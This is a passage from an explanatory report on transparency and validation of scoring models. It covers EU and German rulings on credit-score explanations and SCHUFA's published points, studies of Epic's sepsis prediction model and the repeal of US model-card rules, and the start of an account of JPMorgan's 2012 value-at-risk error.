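The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this position on 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA. According to a summary by the law firm Heuking (2026), an agency that automatically calculates a probability can be making an automated decision if the figure is decisive for what a third party, such as a lender, then does. The agency must then give the explanation itself, which makes practical sense because a lender that buys a score usually knows the number but not how the agency calculated it. The judgment also meant that an agency needed one of the three exceptions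 to produce decisive scores lawfully.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The Court of Justice of the European Union did not say what an explanation must contain until fourteen months later, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

The case began when a mobile phone company refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with a woman called CK in the court papers. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had found her finances too weak. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to explain the logic behind the assessment. D&B went to court, arguing that it did not have to disclose more than it already had because of a trade secret.

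In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that D&B had broken the GDPR. The company had given CK a score and told her that it had given "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her, but this did not let her understand how the score came about. The ruling became final, but D&B provided nothing further. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, declined to do so, saying that D&B had already done enough.

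CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court now had to work out exactly what D&B should hand over. It decided that only an expert could answer that question and appointed one. The expert's minimum list had four items:

- the personal data that D&B had processed to form each factor, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that D&B had assigned to CK for each factor
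- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value, as when a formula treats everyone in their thirties alike

With these items, CK could recalculate her score. The expert also wanted D&B to supply a list of scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and the six months after hers, so that she could check whether the company had used the stated formula.

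The invented lender from the start of this report shows why one person's score is not enough for that check. Its real formula gave the rejected applicant, with one missed payment and a steadiness of 0.4, a default probability of 13.0%. Suppose the lender wanted to hide its use of phone records and showed her this formula instead:

z = −2.6 + 0.7m

With one missed payment, the false formula also gives 13.0%, so her recalculation would succeed. But it gives the same 13.0% for the applicant with a steadiness of 0.6, and the lender's records show 10.0% for him, so checking a second person's score would show that the formula is false.

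The Vienna court had reason to be suspicious, because the information that D&B gave CK, including her score, implied that her credit was very good, while the assessment that reached the phone company had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. The court reasoned that the right to an explanation is worthless if a company can give a false one without anyone being able to tell. In 2022 it asked the EU Court what the GDPR requires.

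### What counts as an explanation

The judges started with the word "meaningful", whose sense varies between the GDPR's language versions. The Dutch version uses a word for "useful" and the Romanian version a word for "relevant", while the German and English words can mean either that information is easy to understand or that it has some value. The judges treated these meanings as complementary, so an explanation has to be both relevant and intelligible.

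The judges then considered the purpose of the information, which is to help a person who faces an automated decision state her view and contest the result. She can't do this properly without understanding the reasons for the result. They concluded that she has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach it. D&B therefore had to explain any difference between the assessment that went to the phone company and the one CK had received.

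A company has to find a simple way to tell the person which of her data it used and how, even if its system is complicated. A complex formula on its own does not satisfy this duty, nor does a detailed description of every computing step, because neither is concise and intelligible.

The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. The invented lender refuses anyone whose default probability is above about 11.8%. The rejected applicant would have scored 6.9% with no missed payment, and 11.7% with the missed payment but a steadiness of 0.48. The lender could therefore tell her that she would have got the loan if she had paid on time every month, or if 48% of her calls had gone to the same five people instead of 40%.

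That is far more useful to her than two lines of algebra. She can dispute the missed payment if the record is wrong and object that her phone calls are none of the lender's business. But she cannot tell whether steadiness predicts default or whether the lender is telling the truth.

The ruling thus deals better with a lack of specialised knowledge than with bad models. CK might have preferred a formula to a clear paragraph of explanation, because a statistician could check the formula but nobody could check the paragraph. The ruling doesn't forbid disclosure of a formula, and the judges did not go through the expert's list item by item. But they quoted official guidelines under which a company need not necessarily disclose its full algorithm, and an agency could use that passage to justify disclosing less.

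### Secrets go to a court or authority

Austrian law supported D&B's claim to secrecy. The country's data protection act generally denied people access to their data where access would compromise a trade secret. The EU judges held that the GDPR rules out such a rule, because the interests must be balanced in each case and a member state cannot fix the outcome in advance.

A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must now give the material to the data protection authority or the court. That body weighs the interests and can order full or partial disclosure, but the person should still learn something.

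This arrangement is a form of confidential review, in which a court, regulator or expert bound to secrecy sees material that the public does not. It suits the expert's list because CK should not see other customers' credit scores, but a judge could compare them with D&B's formula and tell her whether they match. The authority's staff are bound by professional secrecy, so showing them the material carries little risk for the company.

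Under confidential review, the company no longer decides for itself what stays secret, but the review depends on the reviewer's competence. The Vienna court needed an expert just to say what D&B should disclose, and testing a year of scores against a formula is harder than asking for them. The person affected may also have nobody on her side who sees the material. The judges did not guarantee people who ask about a score the access that each side has in a lawsuit over misused trade secrets. In New Jersey, by contrast, Pickett's own expert won access.

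The case then returned to Vienna for the Administrative Court to settle the details, more than five years after another Austrian court had first found in CK's favour.

### The German cases of October 2026

German courts disagreed about whether SCHUFA had to reveal how it weights its criteria. One Bavarian court dismissed a claim for the weights and accepted that SCHUFA could withhold them as trade secrets. But according to Hubrig, the Higher Regional Court in Dresden held that SCHUFA had to reveal them almost without conditions.

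On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice set aside four of the Dresden judgments and sent the cases back for a new hearing (dpa-AFX, *Auskunft über Schufa-Score*, 2026). According to Hesse's *SCHUFA vor Gericht* (2026), SCHUFA does not have to provide any further information for now, but the court made it easier for consumers to prove their case.

The 2023 judgment left refused customers to prove that the score was decisive, although only the bank knows how it reached its decision. Hubrig calls the German court's solution a lightning and thunder rule. If SCHUFA sends a score and the refusal follows immediately, courts will presume that the score caused it, so the customer no longer needs the bank's internal papers.

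The court lets a person demand details of a score's calculation and weighting only after the score has had a noticeable effect on a contract. Hubrig argues that this turns a right to know into a way of limiting damage after the event. The court's condition has some basis in the GDPR, because Article 15 ties the explanation to automated decisions, and an unused score has not led to a decision. But the article requires the explanation "at least in those cases", which leaves room for requiring it in others.

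Hubrig's objection is strong in practice, because someone planning to buy a flat would rather find out what is lowering their score before the bank refuses the mortgage. The condition also makes it harder for outsiders to check the system as a whole. To see whether SCHUFA treats similar people alike, researchers need details from people it rated well as well as from people who were refused. They will learn little about the people rated well if mainly those with a refusal can obtain the details.

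### SCHUFA publishes its points

The Dresden cases concerned information that SCHUFA had given out in 2023, under its old model. Since March 2026, SCHUFA has been moving to a new score that anyone can calculate by hand. It is the sum of the points earned on twelve criteria and ranges from 100 to 999.

For the criterion called payment defaults, SCHUFA publishes these values:

| Payment record | Points |
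|---|---|
| No default | 264 |
| Default paid off two years ago or more | 152 |
| Default paid off one year ago | 135 |
| Default paid off recently | 100 |
| Default still unpaid | No score |

A company may report an unpaid bill as a default if, among other things, the customer has not disputed it and has ignored at least two written reminders. The first reminder must be at least four weeks old, and the company must have warned the customer about the report. While the debt is unpaid, SCHUFA calculates no score and only tells companies that a default exists. Once the customer pays, SCHUFA keeps the entry for three years.

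A woman who gets 264 points for her clean record and 436 from the other eleven criteria has a score of 700. If she had just paid off a default but were otherwise the same, her score would be 536. It would rise to 571 after one year and 588 after two, then return to 700 when SCHUFA deletes the entry at the end of the third year.

She therefore recovers only 52 of the 164 lost points in the first two years, and the other 112 in a single day at the end of the third. Her reliability can hardly change that much overnight. The jump presumably comes from the limit on how long SCHUFA keeps the entry, rather than from any finding about how borrowers behave. Outsiders could not have spotted this under the old formula, or asked SCHUFA to defend it.

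### What publication did not settle

In June 2026 vzbv published a review of complaints that consumer advice centres had received between March and May. Many people said that the new system had lowered their rating even though their finances had not changed. One man's score had gone up under the old system the day before it fell under the new one. Another man, who had more than €300,000 available and no debts, felt wronged by a score of 695.

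The review draws on detailed reports of particularly striking cases. According to a footnote, such reports cannot show how common these problems are, either among people who seek advice or in the general population. People who are content with their scores rarely visit an advice centre. The complaints are still good evidence of the kinds of problem that remain after a company publishes its points.

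Several complainants could see their new score but not why it was worse than the old one, and SCHUFA answered their specific questions with general remarks. Customers cannot use the points table to find out which change in the method hurt them either, because SCHUFA never published the old weights and says that the old and new figures are not directly comparable.

Correcting the data can be hard too. One man told advisers that SCHUFA had the wrong date for his move to his current address. The company would correct it only if he paid for an official certificate of residence, and it did not tell him where the date had come from.

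Other complainants understood the criteria but thought they were wrong. They lost points for moving house, for switching to a cheaper bank account or for not having held a credit card for long. "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" one asked. A 22-year-old objected that the score treated circumstances normal for his age as risks. The points table shows how many points SCHUFA gives for each fact about a person, but not how often people with that fact fail to pay, so it would not support SCHUFA if the company replied that frequent movers default more.

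Outsiders cannot easily test this, because no public record like the ones ProPublica used for COMPAS shows which borrowers with a score of 588 repaid their loans. SCHUFA and its customers have that information. The consumer federation's open questions for lawmakers include how to ensure that the data and models are valid.

The federation also asks how people can find out what effect a score has on whether they get a loan or a phone contract. SCHUFA's table only shows how to calculate the score, and each lender chooses its own cut-off. Suppose one bank requires 550 points and another requires 600. The woman in the example could borrow from the first bank a year after paying her debt, but would have to wait three years to borrow from the second. Unless the banks publish their cut-offs, she won't know where to apply, even if she calculates her score exactly.

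### Did secrecy prevent manipulation?

In 2018 the OpenSchufa campaign asked people to send in their SCHUFA reports so that it could investigate the formula. SCHUFA opposed the campaign, arguing that publishing the formula would encourage abuse and fraud. It suggested that only people trying to manipulate their scores would want to know the details. SCHUFA published the points itself eight years later.

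CK's case is one answer to SCHUFA's question, since she had an obvious and honest reason for wanting the details. SCHUFA's later decision to publish its formula does not prove that its earlier worry was groundless, because it replaced the old formula first and may have chosen criteria that are hard to fake.

A clean payment record is hard to fake. It accounts for more than a quarter of the maximum score, and people keep those points by paying their bills on time or disputing incorrect ones. Someone who does this for the sake of their score also becomes a safer customer, so the lender loses nothing.

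Other criteria are easier to influence. Some people told the advice centres that they felt forced to plan contracts and changes of provider around their score. A man who keeps an expensive bank account to protect his points has a higher score without being more likely to repay. If enough people do the same, the age of a bank account will predict repayment less well. This isn't fraud, though, and the person who overpays for the account bears most of the cost.

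SCHUFA could measure the damage by comparing how well each criterion predicted defaults before and after March 2026. This will take time because borrowers rarely default in the first few months of a loan. For now, the 2018 argument looks overstated for payment defaults and unresolved for criteria that people can easily change.

### Section 37a

A new section 37a of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act took effect on 20 November 2026. It responds to the EU Court's 2023 judgment and uses the GDPR exception for automated decisions that a law authorises. Agencies and lenders may produce and use scores if they meet the conditions published in the official law gazette, Bundesgesetzblatt (2026).

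They may not use:

- sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin
- a person's age, sex or name, or data from their use of social networks
- payments into and out of bank accounts
- address data

The Austrian expert named date of birth, address and sex as examples of the data used for CK's score. A German agency that relies on section 37a could not use any of these.

The list cannot keep out every stand-in for forbidden data. A criterion that rewards old credit cards partly measures age, because a 22-year-old cannot have held a card for fifteen years. It is also unclear whether the time someone has lived at an address counts as address data, because the text does not define the term. The legal committee's reasons in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026) describe the ban as absolute but do not mention length of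 residence.

Every item of data must also be demonstrably relevant to the forecast under a scientifically recognised statistical method. The committee kept this condition from the previous law. It excludes data that predict nothing, but not necessarily the invented lender's steadiness figure. The list of forbidden data does not mention phone records, and steadiness is legally relevant if it predicts default in a proper statistical test, whether or not a lender should be scoring it.

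On request, an agency must tell people which data and criteria it used, how it weighted the most influential ones, what scores it produced and who received them. It must also state how predictive the score is, and the committee suggested using the Gini coefficient for this. The coefficient is calculated from all possible pairs of one borrower who repaid and one who defaulted. If there are no ties, it is twice the share of pairs in which the borrower who repaid had the better score, minus one. A score that ranks 80% of the pairs correctly has a Gini coefficient of 0.6, a coin toss has 0 and a perfect score has 1.

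The Gini coefficient would give regulators and journalists a figure to compare between agencies, which SCHUFA's points table does not, but few people refused credit will know how to use it. It also measures how well the score performs across everyone, so a system with a good coefficient may still be unreliable for a small group such as recent immigrants. The committee recommended that agencies also compare a person's score with those of other parts of the population, which is easier to understand.

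People can contest a decision based on a credit score and have a human make it instead. The committee expected about 20,000 challenges a year and allowed 15 minutes for each, including gathering the data and writing the reply. A clerk can correct an obvious mistake in that time but is unlikely to question the model.

Lenders also have new duties. A bank that refuses a consumer loan because of an agency's report must promptly tell the customer so and pass on the information it received and the categories of data it considered. If the bank's own check of an ordinary consumer loan was automated, the customer can demand a clear explanation of the check's logic and its effect on the decision. These disclosures come closer to revealing the lender's cut-off than anything SCHUFA has published, but the law does not expressly require a bank to state that number.

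The digital industry association Bitkom (2026) objected to the bans, warning in February that an absolute ban on address and account data would endanger established methods of fraud prevention and harm consumers. The committee replied in its report that fraud checks such as matching addresses in online shops fall outside section 37a. The objection about consumers is stronger. Account data would help customers like the man with €300,000, because his score could then take his money into account.

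The Alternative for Germany (AfD), an opposition party, raised a different problem in the committee. It argued that the GDPR still allows automated decisions with a person's explicit consent, so lenders could offer better terms to customers who agree to share the forbidden data, and many would agree. A joint decision by Germany's data protection authorities on 26 November, the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), lends this some support. It states that the exceptions for contracts and consent remain unchanged.

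The authorities also read section 37a narrowly. In their view, it applies directly only to automated decisions, because EU law does not let Germany add its own rules on which data processing is lawful. If a person actually makes the decision and the score is one of several factors, the list of forbidden data does not bind the agency directly, but the agency should still consider it when weighing its own interests against the customer's.

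This reading affects the condition the Federal Court of Justice set in October. Section 37a requires agencies to explain a score on request and does not mention a refused contract, so people could get the details before they are refused one. But SCHUFA could answer that section 37a does not apply to a score no lender has yet relied on, because such a score is not an automated decision.

The GDPR may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to it in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Lenders would then have less need of section 37a and less reason to accept its list of forbidden data. The proposal would also let companies refuse access requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data.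 A credit agency might try to use that rule against a campaign like OpenSchufa, which depended on people requesting their own reports and passing them on.

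## A sepsis prediction model bought by hospitals

Defendants and borrowers had to go to court to get information about the systems that scored them. A hospital that buys prediction software is much better placed to check it, because it is the vendor's customer and keeps the patients' records and the scores. Yet the best-known sepsis alarm in American hospitals had been on the market for about three years when researchers at one hospital showed that it missed most of the sepsis cases there.

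### What Epic sold

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, in which inflammation runs out of control and organs begin to fail. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it, according to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI). Doctors treat it with fluids and antibiotics. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay to a 4% rise in mortality. But the early signs are ambiguous, and doctors often can't be sure that a patient has sepsis until later.

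Epic Systems makes the electronic record software that more than half of US hospitals and health systems use. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, developed from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The model is a logistic regression, the same type of formula as the invented lender's. It includes a penalty that keeps the weights small, to prevent the formula from fitting chance patterns in the sample. The model uses data already in the patient's record, including whether the patient is getting antibiotics.

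The software gave each patient a score from 0 to 100 about every 15 minutes. If the score reached a threshold the hospital had chosen, staff got an alert. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8.

Epic's information sheet for customers put the model's area under the curve, or AUC, at 0.76 to 0.83. If every patient who develops sepsis is paired with every patient who doesn't, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the patient who develops sepsis has the higher score. The Gini coefficient in the German rules on credit scores is the same measure, rescaled so that a coin toss gets 0 instead of 0.5. Epic's figures correspond to a Gini coefficient of 0.52 to 0.66.

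### The test at Michigan

Karandeep Singh, a professor at the University of Michigan's medical school, chaired a committee that oversaw machine learning in the university's health system. The health system already had a licence for Epic's model, but nobody had independently validated it, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

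Singh, Andrew Wong and others did so in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which JAMA Internal Medicine published in June 2021. They took the model's scores for 27,697 adults over 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and worked out from the records which patients had developed sepsis. A stay counted as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if it had a sepsis diagnosis code and the patient showed two signs of widespread inflammation and one of organ failure within six hours. There were 2,552 such stays, or 7%.

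The AUC was 0.63. With alerts at a score of 6 or more, the results for every 1,000 stays looked like this (rounding puts some totals out by one):

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| No sepsis | 159 | 774 | 934 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

The alarm went off for 22 of the 66 patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. Only 22 of the 181 alerts were correct, a positive predictive value of 12%. Staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert.

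Doctors promptly gave antibiotics to 17 of the 22 patients, which leaves 5 whom the alarm might have helped. They also promptly treated 60% of the patients the model missed. In every 1,000 stays, about 23 patients had sepsis and did not get antibiotics in time. The model flagged 5 of them, along with 176 other patients.

### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the findings. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up without the tuning that hospitals need to do first. It argued that their low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, but that ward doctors and nurses should have a higher one, with fewer false alarms. Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. These are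 the 5 in every 1,000 patients mentioned above.

Epic was right that each hospital has to choose how many false alarms to accept, much as a lender chooses its cut-off. But a threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range, and a committee at the Michigan hospital had chosen it for real alerts. With a higher threshold, the model would have missed more than 44 of the 66 patients. Changing the threshold could not have improved the AUC, which summarises the model's performance across all thresholds.

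The company also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, where use of its system was associated with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. This evidence is relevant because a model with a poor AUC could still save lives if its alerts made staff more watchful. But hospitals that install such a system may also be improving their sepsis care in other ways, which could explain the reduction.

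The two sides also disagreed about what counts as sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh objected that this trained the model to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise, and when. He thought Epic's definition was not the one that mattered to hospitals or patients, but he didn't think its analysis was wrong.

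Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, showed how much the timing matters. They took 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital and calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time leaving out more of the later scores:

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
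| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before staff ordered tests or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model looks excellent in the first row and no better than chance in the last. This is probably because a doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, and the order raises the patient's score. An alert after that order counts as a correct prediction, although the doctor already suspected sepsis. In 85% of the hospital stays with sepsis, staff had ordered some relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria.

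Part of the drop occurs because less is known about a patient early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that ignored doctors' orders, and its AUC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51. Predicting sepsis before a doctor suspects it is hard for any model. But the AUC of Epic's model fell further, which suggests that the model relied more on doctors' suspicions.

Sepsis has several official definitions. Dutta and colleagues used three common ones to test a later version of Epic's model on the same 198,494 patient encounters at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. The model's AUC was 0.94 under the definition used for federal quality reporting (2,366 cases), 0.85 under the CDC's (3,881 cases) and 0.89 under Sepsis-3, the one researchers mostly use (5,832 cases). Sepsis is not a new concept like steadiness, but a vendor can still choose among respectable definitions,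 and a buyer who sees only the AUC won't know how much that choice affected it.

### The second version

Other hospitals also tested the original model, with mixed results. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the AUCs in external validations ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports a sensitivity of 14.7% and a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments.

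Epic released a second version in November 2022. It uses a large set of decision trees instead of a single formula, with each tree correcting errors left by earlier trees, and is trained to predict Sepsis-3. Hospitals can also retrain it on data from their own past patients. The new model is harder to read than the old formula, but it is clearly better.

The main evidence is *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which tested the old and new versions of the model on the same patients, across 227,091 encounters at four large health systems. The new version had an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, depending on the site, and the old one between 0.65 and 0.84. When the researchers counted only the new version's scores from before staff first acted on a suspicion of sepsis, its AUC was 0.80 to 0.90.

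The model still produces many false alarms. The researchers set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. Their results imply that for every 1,000 encounters at the University of Michigan, it would catch 25 of 41 cases and raise about 160 false alarms. At MetroHealth, a public safety-net hospital in Cleveland, it would catch 11 of 18 and raise about 40. The threshold needed to reach 60% was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more cases or get many more false alarms.

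The Michigan count also leaves out the 30% of patients with sepsis who met the criteria in their first hour, before the blood test that the model needs. Wong and colleagues warn that live alerts may have made the model look more accurate than it was, because a doctor who sees an alert may order the cultures and antibiotics that help define the case as sepsis. They found no jump in sepsis rates after the switch to live alerts, which suggests that this effect was small. They did not measure whether the model saved lives.

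Epic told the researchers that 731 hospitals were using the new version by August 2025. More than 100 health care organisations were still using the original, four years after the first Michigan study.

### Why hospitals did not find the weakness sooner

When the software misses a case of sepsis, hospital staff are unlikely to notice its failure. A doctor usually recognises the patient's condition anyway and starts treatment, so nobody has a reason to look up the score. If the alarm goes off after the doctor has ordered antibiotics, it seems to confirm that the software works. Someone has to compare thousands of scores with the times of diagnosis and treatment to see the pattern of missed and late alarms.

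Hospitals also had reasons to turn on the alarm without examining it closely. Federal agencies judge them on how they handle sepsis, treatment guidelines recommend screening for it, and Epic's model was built into the record software they already owned.

The model's formula was proprietary, and this secrecy contributed to the damage. The Michigan researchers, quoted in HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021), said that such products rested on an "underbelly of confidential, non-peer-reviewed model performance documents". Epic said that its customers had "complete transparency" into the model. Even if they did, independent specialists did not, and one of them might have noticed that the model used antibiotics as an input and treated the doctor's intervention as the onset of sepsis. Little had changed by 2025, when Wong and colleagues reported Epic's own test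 results for the second version and cited a Microsoft Teams meeting with two people from the company as their source.

But hospitals could still run the decisive test despite the secrecy. The Michigan researchers needed only the model's scores and the patients' records, which every hospital using the model had. ProPublica had similarly needed only scores and court records to test COMPAS.

Many hospitals lacked people who could test the model carefully. Dutta and colleagues show how much work such a test takes. The team matched each of the model's inputs to the local records and trained it on about 250,000 past encounters. They then ran it for more than five months, storing the scores without showing them to doctors. They wrote database queries for three definitions of sepsis and checked a random sample of 35 records by hand. The team included emergency doctors and infectious disease specialists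 from Harvard's teaching hospitals. A hospital without such staff would have to hire an independent validation team like those at large banks.

Small hospitals also have too few sepsis cases to measure a model's accuracy precisely, even if they have the expertise. Mass General Brigham includes two critical access hospitals, a federal category for small, mostly rural hospitals. Together they had 31 sepsis cases by the CDC's definition over the whole study. If an alarm caught 10 of the 31, the measured sensitivity would be 32%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 50%. With Michigan's 2,552 cases, the uncertainty is about two percentage points either way.

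Test results from large hospitals may not apply to small hospitals that rely on them. A study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals found that the original model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The published tests come largely from university hospitals with very sick patients, so they may make the model look worse than it would be in a small town, but a hospital there couldn't be sure from those tests alone.

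Health systems often put sepsis tools into use without validating them internally, according to Wong and colleagues, who cite a 2025 survey analysis of US hospitals by Nong and others. That analysis appeared more than three years after the Michigan findings made national news.

### A label for predictive software

The US health department tried to help buyers by making vendors disclose more. Its health technology office, ONC, certifies electronic record software. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified products, according to the National Law Review. A rule that ONC (2024) published in January 2024 required certified software that came with a predictive tool to give users a set of facts about the tool, known as source attributes.

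From January 2025, developers had to disclose 31 items of information about a tool, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These covered who built and paid for the tool, who it was meant for, its known risks, the data it learned from, how the developer had validated it and how well it performed. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that the description had to be in plain language and available to the software's users on screen or through a link. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

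A vendor could disclose these facts, including the model's training data and AUC, and still keep its weights and code secret. Under the rule, users rather than the government were to decide whether a tool was valid, fair and safe, as Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains.

ONC later proposed to remove the requirement, which it called the AI "model card". Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that the office cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, along with the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels in a February letter to ONC about the plan.

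The office adopted the proposal on 26 October 2026. It removed the model cards, according to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, and the duty to manage risks. It scaled back much of the rest of the package. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reports that it removed 14 of its 60 certification criteria. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* proposal had listed 34 for removal. Most of the final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), takes effect on 27 December 2026 and the rest on 1 January 2027.

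The lack of demonstrated utility is a weak reason for abolishing a requirement less than two years old, since there had been little time to demonstrate any. A better argument for abolishing it is that many buyers could not have used the cards. Epic's information sheet had given hospitals an AUC years before any rule required one. The number was reassuring, and a manager who didn't know how Epic had defined sepsis had no reason to doubt it. Similarly, SCHUFA's customers could add up their points but not judge whether the points made sense.

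A card for the original model could still have given a sepsis specialist good reason to ask for a local test, because it would have shown that the cases came from billing codes, that the data came from three health systems and was several years old, and that antibiotics were among the inputs. One such specialist could have warned many hospitals. But the rule entitled only the software's users to this information, so a hospital without a specialist could not count on an outsider to read the card for it.

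Even a specialist could not have learned from a card how the model would perform at a particular hospital. An accurate card for the second version might give an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86, the range Epic found at its three test sites. Three of the four health systems in the 2026 study got an AUC outside that range or at its edge, and each needed a different threshold. A hospital can find its own threshold only by running the model on its own patients.

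## The risk model behind JPMorgan's 2012 trading loss

JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, had plenty of specialists, unlike the many hospitals that lacked the staff to test the sepsis alarm they had bought. In January 2012 its Chief Investment Office switched to a new formula for estimating how much it could lose in a day. The bank had built the formula itself, held the data and employed a group to check such models, but it didn't find an arithmetic error in the calculation until May. By December the portfolio whose risk the formula was supposed to measure had lost $6.2 billion.

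A JPMorgan task force published a 130-page report on the loss in January 2013, and a US Senate subcommittee published a 300-page report on it that March.

### Value at risk

The formula calculated value at risk, or VaR, which is an estimate of the most that a set of investments could lose over a given period, at a stated level of confidence. Suppose a trader has held the same investments for 100 days, and the ten worst days brought these losses, in millions of dollars:

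40, 31, 25, 20, 17, 14, 12, 11, 9, 8

The trader lost more than $14 million on five of the 100 days, so the one-day VaR at 95% confidence is $14 million. If the future resembles those 100 days, the trader will lose more than that on about one day in twenty.

VaR doesn't measure how far losses could exceed it. If the worst loss had been $400 million instead of $40 million, the VaR would still be $14 million. A one-day figure also makes most sense for investments that the trader could sell within a day.

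Because its holdings change, a bank usually estimates VaR by calculating how past movements in market prices would affect its current portfolio. The result depends on measuring those movements correctly. Managers set a limit on VaR, and a unit that exceeds it is supposed to cut its positions or ask for a higher limit.

### A hedge that tripled in size

At the end of 2011, JPMorgan held about $400 billion more in deposits than it had lent out, and its Chief Investment Office invested most of the difference in safe bonds. The office also ran a smaller set of trades called the Synthetic Credit Portfolio, which was meant to offset some of the bank's losses if borrowers defaulted.

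The portfolio consisted mainly of credit default swaps. Zeissler, Bennett and Metrick (2014), in *JPMorgan Chase London Whale Z*, compare these contracts to insurance. The buyer pays a regular premium, and the seller pays out if a named company defaults. But the buyer doesn't need to have lent the company anything. The contract gains value when default looks more likely, so traders can use it to bet on changes in a company's creditworthiness.

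In December 2011 the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the chief financial officer told the office to shrink the portfolio. New international rules were about to raise the bank's risk-weighted assets, the figure that determines how much capital a bank must hold. The traders were also supposed to keep the cost of shrinking the portfolio low and remain able to profit from unexpected bankruptcies.

Bruno Iksil, a senior trader at JPMorgan, proposed buying more protection against defaults by risky companies and paying for part of it by selling protection on safer ones. The net amount insured in the portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in three months. The protection the bank had bought then lost value faster than the protection it had sold, and the bank lost the difference. Other traders called Iksil the London Whale because his trades were large enough to move prices.

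### A new model in January

In January 2012 the office exceeded its VaR limit for four days in a row, and pushed the whole bank over its limit too. According to the Senate report, Dimon approved a temporary increase in the bank-wide limit, from $125 million to $140 million. The office expected the breaches to end soon, because a new VaR model was nearly ready. The new model came into use on 30 January, and the office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million.

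The bank had plausible reasons to replace the model. The traders thought the old one overstated the portfolio's risk, and the bank needed one that met the new capital rules. But the people pressing for the new model also wanted the lower risk figure it produced.

A quantitative analyst in the London office built the model. The task force found that he had never developed a VaR model before and had not received the help he asked for. The bank's Model Review Group, which was separate from the trading unit, had to approve his work. Staff in the Chief Investment Office urged the group to hurry because the unit was over its limit. The task force found some evidence that the reviewers sped up, and thought this may have made them more willing to overlook flaws. The reviewers asked for only limited back-testing, which compares a model's past estimates with the losses that followed.

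The reviewers did notice one serious weakness, which was that someone had to copy and paste data by hand between a series of Excel spreadsheets to run the model. They described this process as "error prone" but approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate it, which the office never did.

### Dividing by the sum

The bank examined the model closely in early May, after the losses became public, and found several errors. According to the task force's appendix, quoted in Dear Analyst's *Breaking down an Excel error that led to a $6.2B loss* (2020), the most significant was a mistake in calculating relative changes in hazard rates. A hazard rate is the rate at which the market expects a company to default.

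Suppose the rate rises from 2.0% to 2.2%. The analyst meant to divide the change by the average of the two rates:

(2.2 − 2.0) ÷ 2.1 = 9.5%

The spreadsheet divided it by their sum:

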